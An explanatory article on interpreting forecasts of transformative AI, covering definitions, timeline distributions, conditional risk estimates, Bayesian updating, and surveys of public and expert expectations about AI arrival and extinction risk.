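# How people interpret and update on stated probabilities of near-term transformative AI

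## What does a stated probability of transformative AI say?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders publish estimates of when it will arrive, usually as a probability by a given date, such as 10% by 2036 or 50% by 2030. Some also publish the chance that it ends in catastrophe. These estimates reach newspapers, legislators and the general public, who mostly cannot check them and must decide how much to change their own expectations in response. Researchers have studied parts of that process with surveys and experiments, but few experiments have shown people a dated probability of transformative AI and measured their response. How a reader should interpret such a probability depends on what the forecaster meant by it.

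### The event

Holden Karnofsky set out the usual meaning of the term in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. (Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, now calls itself Coefficient Giving.) Karnofsky's short definition is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A longer one gives three ways to qualify, any of which is enough:

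- AI that could do, without human help, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that is itself the main driver of such a transition.

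Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be a looser term. A system that sped up science enormously but failed at much of office work would be transformative without being AGI.

Beyond that rough description, writers on AGI do not agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Other definitions depend on whether AI can beat the best human experts, pursue goals of its own, or automate AI research. The report also separates three dates that forecasters tend to treat as one: when a capability first exists inside a company, when people widely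 use it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag may be much shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 do not necessarily disagree.

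Forecast dates can differ by decades between similar descriptions of transformative AI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Under the original analysis, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two descriptions are so close in meaning that the difference between the events is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

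Readers can also misjudge the size of the event. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the organisation's definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the change after the Black Death or the two world wars. This is one organisation's experience, not a survey, but the confusion is plausible. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) noted that consulting firms were already discussing how AI transforms business, and that such effects fall far short of an industrial revolution. Someone who hears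 "30% chance of transformative AI by 2030" and pictures a better smartphone may agree with the claim without understanding it.

### A degree of belief, spread over dates

The probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next ten years is a degree of belief about a single event, because those years cannot be repeated to count how often it arrives. A forecaster who says 20% is about as confident of its arrival as of drawing a red ball from a bag in which 20 of the 100 balls are red, and should think a bet on it at four to one is fair. The outcome will not settle whether 20% was a good estimate, since events with a 20% chance do happen. One can check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts by seeing whether about a fifth of the events they gave a 20% chance happened. That check is not available for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no expert has a track record of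 predicting it.

In the 2016 Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky gave a probability of transformative AI within twenty years and also said how firmly he held it. He put the chance at 10% or more "with moderate robustness" and 1% or more "with high robustness". He meant that he was highly confident a thorough investigation would end at 1% or more, and only fairly confident it would end at 10% or more. Most forecasters don't say how firmly they hold their estimates, even though two people who both write "10%" may differ a good deal in how much evidence it would take to change their minds.

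A single probability for a single date is also only one point on a larger object. A timeline, in the sense forecasters use, is a whole distribution: a set of probabilities spread over all the dates on which the event might happen, with some left over for never. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Cumulative probability by the end of the year |
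|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2027. The median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2030, because the cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2029 and 53% a year later. (If the eight percentage points for 2030 are spread evenly across the year, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in August.) Both "2027" and "2030" accurately summarize the same beliefs. This forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that 2027 will pass without transformative AI, which anyone who hears only the modal year is unlikely to guess. A forecaster who gave "never" more than 50% would have no median date, but could still consider 2027 the most likely year.

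Real timelines have this lopsided shape because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late. In the best-known case, the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031; several newspapers confused the modal year with the medians.

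Even a median hides most of what a forecaster believes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave dates in August for an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
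| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart. The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the date by which they would be close to certain. For this reason, Adamczewski advises against reducing survey results to one median year and would give two points instead, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 for the 2023 researchers, with the answers about tasks and occupations combined. No respondent answered a question about either year. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merged the curves.

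### Arrival, catastrophe and conditions

The probability that transformative AI arrives is separate from the probability that it goes badly. The second is informally called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of surveyed AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but this finding doesn't include a date for AGI.

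For catastrophes that need advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe by some year is roughly the chance that the AI has arrived by then multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it has. Someone who puts arrival at 80% and catastrophe given arrival at 5% gets a p(doom) of 4%, and so does someone who puts them at 10% and 40%, although they disagree widely about both estimates. News that brought arrival closer should alarm the second person far more, because they think catastrophe is much more likely once the AI arrives.

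The probability of catastrophe "given arrival" is a conditional probability, meaning it assumes that some other event happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election, where an ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win and a conditional one is how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI forecasters often attach conditions to their probabilities, and people easily leave them out when repeating the forecasts.

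A probability can mislead if the scenario it assumes is left out. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers from May and June to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments that score predictions of world events). Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is a lower bar than extinction. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gave 10%. To get an unconditional figure, a reader has to estimate how likely each scenario is. A reader who, for simplicity, considers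 only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 30% chance would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Reporting that "experts put the risk at 10%", without the condition, would give a figure more than twice as high.

Timelines are conditional too. For their August dates for an Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks a government may well step in should expect later dates, even if they accept everything in the forecast.

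### How far a forecast should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and then learns that a forecaster says 50%. Probability theory has a rule for this, Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the reader believed beforehand, here 10% against 90%, or 1 to 9, and the posterior odds are what the reader should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is that the forecaster published "50%". If the reader thinks the forecaster is three times as likely to publish such a number when the AI is coming by 2030 as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25%. If the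 forecaster would have published it either way, because their job or fundraising depends on it, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10%. How sure the forecaster sounds matters only to the extent that it correlates with being right.

Hardly anyone could state their likelihood ratio for a stranger's forecast. A cruder measure needs only three numbers: what a person believed before, what the forecast was, and what the person believed after. The learning weight is the share of the gap that the person closes:

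posterior = prior + weight × (forecast − prior)

A reader who starts at 10%, hears 50% and gives it a weight of 0.3 ends at 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 22%. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the forecast, 1 means the reader adopted it, and a negative weight means the reader moved away from it. In Bayes' terms, going from 10% to 22% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The weight depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Some statisticians prefer the logarithm of the odds because it treats the step from 1% to 2% as a large one. On that scale, a weight of 0.3 would leave the same reader at about 18%.

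A small learning weight is often reasonable. The reader may already have known the forecast, so the 10% takes it into account and moving again would count it twice. A similar problem arises when two forecasters rely on the same evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. The biggest single reason was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, made by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. A reader who had already studied METR's estimate has less to learn from their forecasts.

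The reader may also distrust the source, and past accuracy is some guide to whether they should. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader who gives company leaders' forecasts almost no weight because they have something to sell is therefore probably discounting them too much. These were short-range forecasts, though, so they are weaker evidence about how far to trust a forecast for 2040.

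The forecaster and the reader may also have different events in mind. If a reader gives a 10% chance to an economic upheaval that everyone can see, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance to an AI system that exists inside one company, the reader should not move much closer to 50%. An experimenter who doesn't check which event each of them means will record the reader as unresponsive.

The November update shows forecasters applying Bayes' rule to their own forecasts. Lifland and colleagues have a computer model that generates many possible futures. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate, a speed-up to which even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance by that month. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up. In those futures, the median date for AI replacing the best human researchers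 was February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the dates moved later again. This is a crude use of Bayes' rule, with a likelihood of one for the runs they kept and zero for the rest. Its obvious weakness is that the result now depends on simulated futures that Lifland and colleagues had thought improbable, and they spend part of the update asking what the model had got wrong.

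### When a date passes

If 2027 ends and transformative AI has not arrived, that too is evidence. The invented forecaster above had 20% on that year. The 20% is gone, and the other 80% has to be scaled up to make 100%, by dividing each remaining figure by 0.8:

| Year | Before | After 2027 passes without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 18.75% |
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| Later or never | 47% | 58.75% |

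Arrival in each remaining year is now more likely than it was. Yet the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 has dropped from 53% to about 41%, and the median has moved beyond 2030. Someone who sees the forecaster announce a later median in January 2028 may suspect that the forecaster has backed down, but the new median follows arithmetically from beliefs the forecaster stated a year earlier.

Sarma and colleagues mention a pattern, drawn from a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. This may be a failure to learn, but consistent beliefs can produce the same pattern. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year, as long as it has not yet arrived, will always have a median forecast about 23 years away, whether in 1990 or 2020. Whether that person failed to learn depends on whether they should have revised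 the 3% as the technology changed.

In practice, a year without transformative AI also brings other evidence about when it will arrive. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast based on what that year's models implied about the trend. He calculated that if the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Faster doubling could have brought the forecast date closer, even though transformative AI didn't arrive that year.

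### Forecasts from 2026 side by side

Between April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year they expect this if it happens (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The table shows their answers alongside the AI Futures Project's November update and the community forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post predictions.

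| Source | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
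| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | Dates assume this happens before 2100 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
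| Metaculus, early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | The site's own test for AGI, easier than many definitions | None | Median about 2033 |

The LEAP row is easy to misread as "experts expect AGI by 2050". Because the dates assume that AGI comes this century, and the experts gave that only 80%, each figure needs multiplying by 0.8. That leaves about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and an unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is approximate, since it combines medians from different questions.)

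The AI Futures Project gives at least 35% to expert-beating AI before 2028, while LEAP's large panel gives about 20% to something similar by 2039. Their definitions explain only part of the gap. LEAP's event includes a price limit, requires a product on the market, and needs a majority of panelists to agree that it has happened, all of which push the date back. But the AI Futures Project's definition requires more ability, since the AI must beat top experts at virtually everything, and its date is still earlier. Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate appeared and might answer differently now. The remaining gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself.

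## What do people expect before they are given a number?

How readers respond to a published forecast depends on what they already expected. A forecast of "50% by 2030" will reassure someone who assumes that AGI is two years away, but may alarm someone who assumes it will never come. Surveys find many people in both groups, though it is often hard to tell whether results differ because respondents hold different views or because they were asked different questions.

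### When the public expects advanced AI

The most detailed dates come from a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Of the 4,046 randomly sampled adults invited to take part between June and October 2024, 1,026 responded. For each of six developments, respondents first chose whether AI will or will not lead to it. Those who chose "will" then picked a period, from less than one year to more than 20 years.

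| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| Computers and robots that do all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

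The last row is the closest to AGI, and fewer people expected it than any other item. Fors Connolly and colleagues say in their summary that respondents placed AGI more than 20 years away, but only about 5% picked that period. Among people who expected it at all, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

The 72% who answered "never" are probably less sceptical than they look. On a yes-or-no question, someone who thinks the chance is 30% has to answer "will not". Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that the wording also made their respondents more sceptical. It resembles the question about occupations, for which AI researchers gave much later dates than for the one about tasks.

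Americans gave far earlier dates when surveys did not define the terms. In 2023 the Sentience Institute asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how soon three kinds of AI would exist. The median answers were two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five years for both "human-level artificial intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence". The three-year gap between AGI and human-level AI makes it unlikely that respondents had the usual definition of AGI in mind. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an older survey in which Americans gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2026. AI researchers at the time gave the same chance by 2061.

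In more recent surveys with precisely defined events, the public usually expects slower progress than experts do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's two medians imply that task length doubles in eight months, then takes about ten years to grow from three hours to eight. The two medians may come from different people, but a respondent who was extrapolating a trend would not have given both answers.

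The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The public's average was 7.25, almost unchanged from nine months earlier, although experts and superforecasters had raised theirs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in the panel's early surveys, the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. Most of LEAP's public members were especially active participants in earlier research, so they have probably thought about such questions more than most Americans.

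A study that paid people to think for longer found something different. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, recruited 401 members of the public through an online research platform between October 2025 and February 2026. They paid them $30 to $40 for a survey that took participants eight hours on average. Respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030:

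| Group | Slow: a capable assistant | Moderate: an effective collaborator | Rapid: better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

Here the public gave rapid progress a higher chance than economists or superforecasters did. This may reflect guessing rather than conviction. Someone with no idea would give each of the three scenarios a one-in-three chance, and a few such people would raise the average for the scenario that others thought least likely.

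Members of the public who expect very capable AI may not expect it to transform the economy. When Karger and colleagues told respondents to assume the rapid scenario, the public's median forecast for annual economic growth was 3.5% around 2030 and 4.5% around 2050, compared with 2.4% and 2.8% without that assumption. Growth of 4.5% would be very good for a rich country, but far short of an industrial revolution. Economists forecast lower growth than the public, at 3.5% around 2050. A reader with these expectations could accept a forecast of AGI by 2030 and still not expect transformative AI.

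From March 31 to April 2, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how AI compares with professionals at 22 kinds of work now and how it will compare in ten years. The answers for now and for ten years ahead differed little. For creating software, 34% thought AI was better than people now, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the shares were 26% and 28%. The biggest rise was for diagnosing illness, from 22% to 31%. Yet in the same survey, 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so "eventually", which for many of them must mean a long time from now.

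### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Pollsters usually ask the public to rate their concern about extinction or its likelihood on a scale, and rarely ask for a probability. Their results vary with the wording. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about extinction in 2023 and repeated the question in the spring of 2026. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults, between October 23 and 27, whether several predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports the highest share.

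| Survey of Americans | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | The possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | The same possibility | 52% concerned |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | That AI "is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
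| YouGov, March–April 2026 | The possibility that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | A potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

People can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely, as a parent can worry about a house fire while putting the chance well below 1%. Only the Yahoo/YouGov question is about likelihood. In its results, 53% chose "likely" and 47% "unlikely", with no "not sure" answers shown. In the spring 2026 poll, which did offer that option, 18% were not sure how concerned they were. Some of the 53% would probably have chosen "not sure" if they could.

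YouGov's repeated question got almost the same result in the spring of 2026 as in 2023, but liberals and conservatives have since diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

Public estimates look much lower when the answer is a percentage and the event has a date. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The public's median answer was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The LEAP panel is not the Yahoo/YouGov sample, and "at some point" leaves more time than "by 2050". Still, it would be strange for most Americans to think human extinction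 more likely than not while giving a far smaller disaster about one chance in three. A better explanation is that many people who tick "somewhat likely" do not mean more than 50%. Their estimates fall much further when they are asked for odds.

### What people think the experts expect

A person's prior often includes a guess about what experts think. If the guess is wrong, a published expert forecast may surprise them even when it agrees with their own view.

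For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. A machine could transform the economy without feeling anything, so the answers are weak evidence of when people expect transformative AI.

The two groups gave similar forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups, and the median chance by 2034 was 30% among the public and 25% among researchers. Individual answers varied widely. The public's average year for a 50% chance was 2179, because some people gave dates centuries away. People could not answer "never" to that question, although the median member of the public, asked separately, gave a 25% chance that AI would never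 have subjective experience.

Both groups also guessed what each group would forecast, and their guesses tended to be too early. However, when the question fixed a probability and asked for a year, each group guessed its own members' timeline accurately. If people make the same mistake about AGI, some readers of a survey of researchers will learn that the experts expect AGI later than those readers had assumed. Even a forecast that a journalist presents as startlingly soon could then make them expect AGI later than they did before. It is uncertain whether people make this mistake about AGI, since company leaders talk publicly about AGI far more than about machine feelings.

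### Held beliefs or quick answers?

Survey respondents will answer almost any question, even one they have never considered. Fors Connolly and colleagues admit that they do not know how informed their respondents' guesses were. There is good evidence that many answers about AI are quick reactions.

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it. The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely. The Swedish answers are also odd, because more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match people at every job.

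Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever position a question presents. When the Sentience Institute asked about support for government regulation that slows AI down, 71% supported it, but when it asked about opposition instead, 37% were opposed. These figures add up to 108%. Apart from sampling error, they could not exceed 100% if everyone had answered on the substance. The effect is real but fairly small, and most of the support would remain after correcting for it.

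The contradictions are also less serious than they seem. Someone who gives a 45% chance to AI staying below human intelligence and a 40% chance to AI escaping control might reasonably call both "somewhat likely". An AI system might also be superhuman at hacking or persuasion but unable to fix a boiler, which would make the Swedish answers consistent. Asking for percentages would have shown which respondents were confused and which were using a vague phrase.

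There is also evidence that people hold real beliefs about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues found three groups of people with similar answers. The largest, 47% of respondents, expected medical advances and little harm. Most people in the second group, 42% of respondents, expected medical advances along with mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence, but only 30% of the group expected better living standards. The remaining 11% of respondents expected little of anything. Random answers would not produce these groups, and people who agreed with everything would also have expected better living standards. It is also hard to explain as noise why concern rose among American liberals but not conservatives, though some of those liberals may have adopted the view of their political side without thinking much about AI.

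The total expressing concern was stable from 2023 to spring 2026, but that does not establish that individual views were stable. The same people may have stayed worried, or different people may have ticked "somewhat concerned" each time. Researchers can only find out which by surveying the same people repeatedly.

### Fear and behaviour

Published poll totals do not show how many of the people who say AI may destroy humanity also find chatbots helpful. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, compares the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who say AI may destroy humanity with the 85% of chatbot users who find chatbots helpful, and argues that people who express this fear do not seem to live as if they believed it. But only 58% of respondents had ever used a chatbot, so those who find chatbots helpful make up about 49% of the sample. As few as 2% of adults could belong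 to both groups, though the real overlap is surely larger. Frequent users made up only about 19% of adults, and in principle all of them could be among the 47% who think the destruction of humanity unlikely.

People's greater concern about other things is better evidence that their fear of extinction from AI is shallow. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on personal privacy. In YouGov's 2023 poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. Respondents could say they were concerned about everything at once, so these surveys don't show what anyone would give up to reduce the risk. But a person who expected extinction within a few years would presumably not be more worried about privacy.

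People also expect AI to affect society more than it affects them. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 61% thought AI would affect society "a lot", but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives that much. Similarly, 64% expected fewer jobs in the United States, but only 36% of employed respondents were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Some of them may be right, since a nurse can expect office jobs to disappear and still expect to keep her own. Human extinction, however, would kill every respondent alive at the time. Someone who thinks it likely but expects AI to have little effect on their own life either expects extinction to come after their death or has not connected the two beliefs.

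People's fear of AI can be sincere even if they keep using it, because individuals can do so little about the risk. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 20% has no strong reason to give up chatbots, since doing so would lose them a useful tool and barely lower the risk. Similarly, many people who accept the science of climate change still fly. Worried citizens can support collective action, and many do. In the spring 2026 poll, 75% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, and 69% in the Sentience Institute's survey supported a six-month pause in development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, which is a sensible position for someone who sees both serious danger and large benefits.

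That defence works against the argument from chatbot use, but it does not show that people hold the belief firmly. Saying in a survey that you support a pause is as easy as ticking "somewhat likely". Career changes, savings and votes would be better tests, but polls like these do not measure them.

Many people seem to have a real but vague sense that AI is powerful and could be dangerous, without a date or a probability in mind. This can make it harder to measure how far a forecast moves them. If an experimenter asks for a percentage, shows an expert's figure and asks again, the "prior" may be a number that the respondent made up a minute earlier. A large change may then mean only that the respondent had no firm estimate to begin with. And if a respondent has just called extinction "somewhat likely", it is unclear whether an expert's 10% is higher or lower than they expected.

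## Does the form of a number change the answer?

Asking for a number avoids vague phrases like "somewhat likely", but people's answers still depend on the kind of number requested. Psychologists call this a framing effect, which occurs when wording or format changes people's answers while the content stays the same. Format can change both the probabilities people give and how they react to figures they see. Evidence on the probabilities people give comes mostly from surveys about extinction and AI timelines. Evidence on their reactions comes mostly from research on job-loss forecasts and health risks, so it applies less directly to transformative AI.

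### Percentages and odds

The largest effect appeared in a survey attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters involving nuclear weapons, disease and AI. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

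The institute then asked the same sample the question in another form. It first showed respondents ten example events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
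|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. Few policies would make sense under both estimates.

The format had much less effect on how people rated AI relative to other dangers. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This is only a rough comparison, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio, but it fits with people having some sense of how AI compares with other threats and hardly any sense of the absolute level of risk.

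A likely cause of the drop is anchoring, in which people give estimates close to a number or range they have just seen. The percentages people meet in daily life, such as election forecasts, mostly lie between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible may write 1% or 2%. Odds in daily life tend to describe lotteries and freak accidents, so the same person might answer "one in a million" when asked for odds. In an earlier survey of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common answer for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was about 15%.

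But anchoring to the 1–99% range cannot be the whole explanation. When the tournament's public sample gave percentages for extinction from AI by 2030, the median was 0.001%, so at least half of them answered 0.001% or lower. People also adjust their percentages to the length of time in the question. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans recruited online, found median chances of human extinction of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. A constant risk of 5% per century would add up to about 23% over 500 years, close to the 20% median. Respondents may have thought about how risk accumulates, or they may have just chosen a small number, a slightly bigger one and a moderate one, which would produce much the same pattern.

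### Odds or examples?

The institute's follow-up replaced percentages with odds, but it also showed people examples of events, some of them extremely rare. People who had just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president might have given tiny answers in any format, so the result doesn't establish that odds alone lower estimates of extinction risk.

An experiment could separate the two causes by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question:

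| | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Coin landing tails, 50%; dying in a car accident, 1% | Dying from lightning, 0.0003%; newborn becoming president, 0.00001% |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Coin landing tails, 1 in 2; dying in a car accident, 1 in 100 | Dying from lightning, 1 in 300,000; newborn becoming president, 1 in 10 million |

The two rows will differ whichever examples people see if the odds format matters most, and the two columns will differ if the examples matter most. Adding two groups that see no examples, one for each format, would show what each format does alone. I don't know which result to expect, and commenters on the tournament disagreed. Some expected the odds format to have a strong effect even with minimal examples, while others expected the rare examples to account for most of the effect.

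Comparisons are another way to test such answers. A survey could ask whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than a person dying from lightning. A 2% chance of extinction would be 6,000 times the chance of dying from lightning, while a 1 in 30 million chance would be a hundredth of it. Most people could probably say which is closer to their view, even if they could not defend a number. Surveys could also ask for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then ask people to narrow it down.

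### Are experts affected too?

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave their estimates as percentages, with medians of 3% and 0.38%, respectively, for extinction from AI by 2100. If those figures also depend heavily on the format, a commonly cited reason for taking the risk seriously becomes much weaker.

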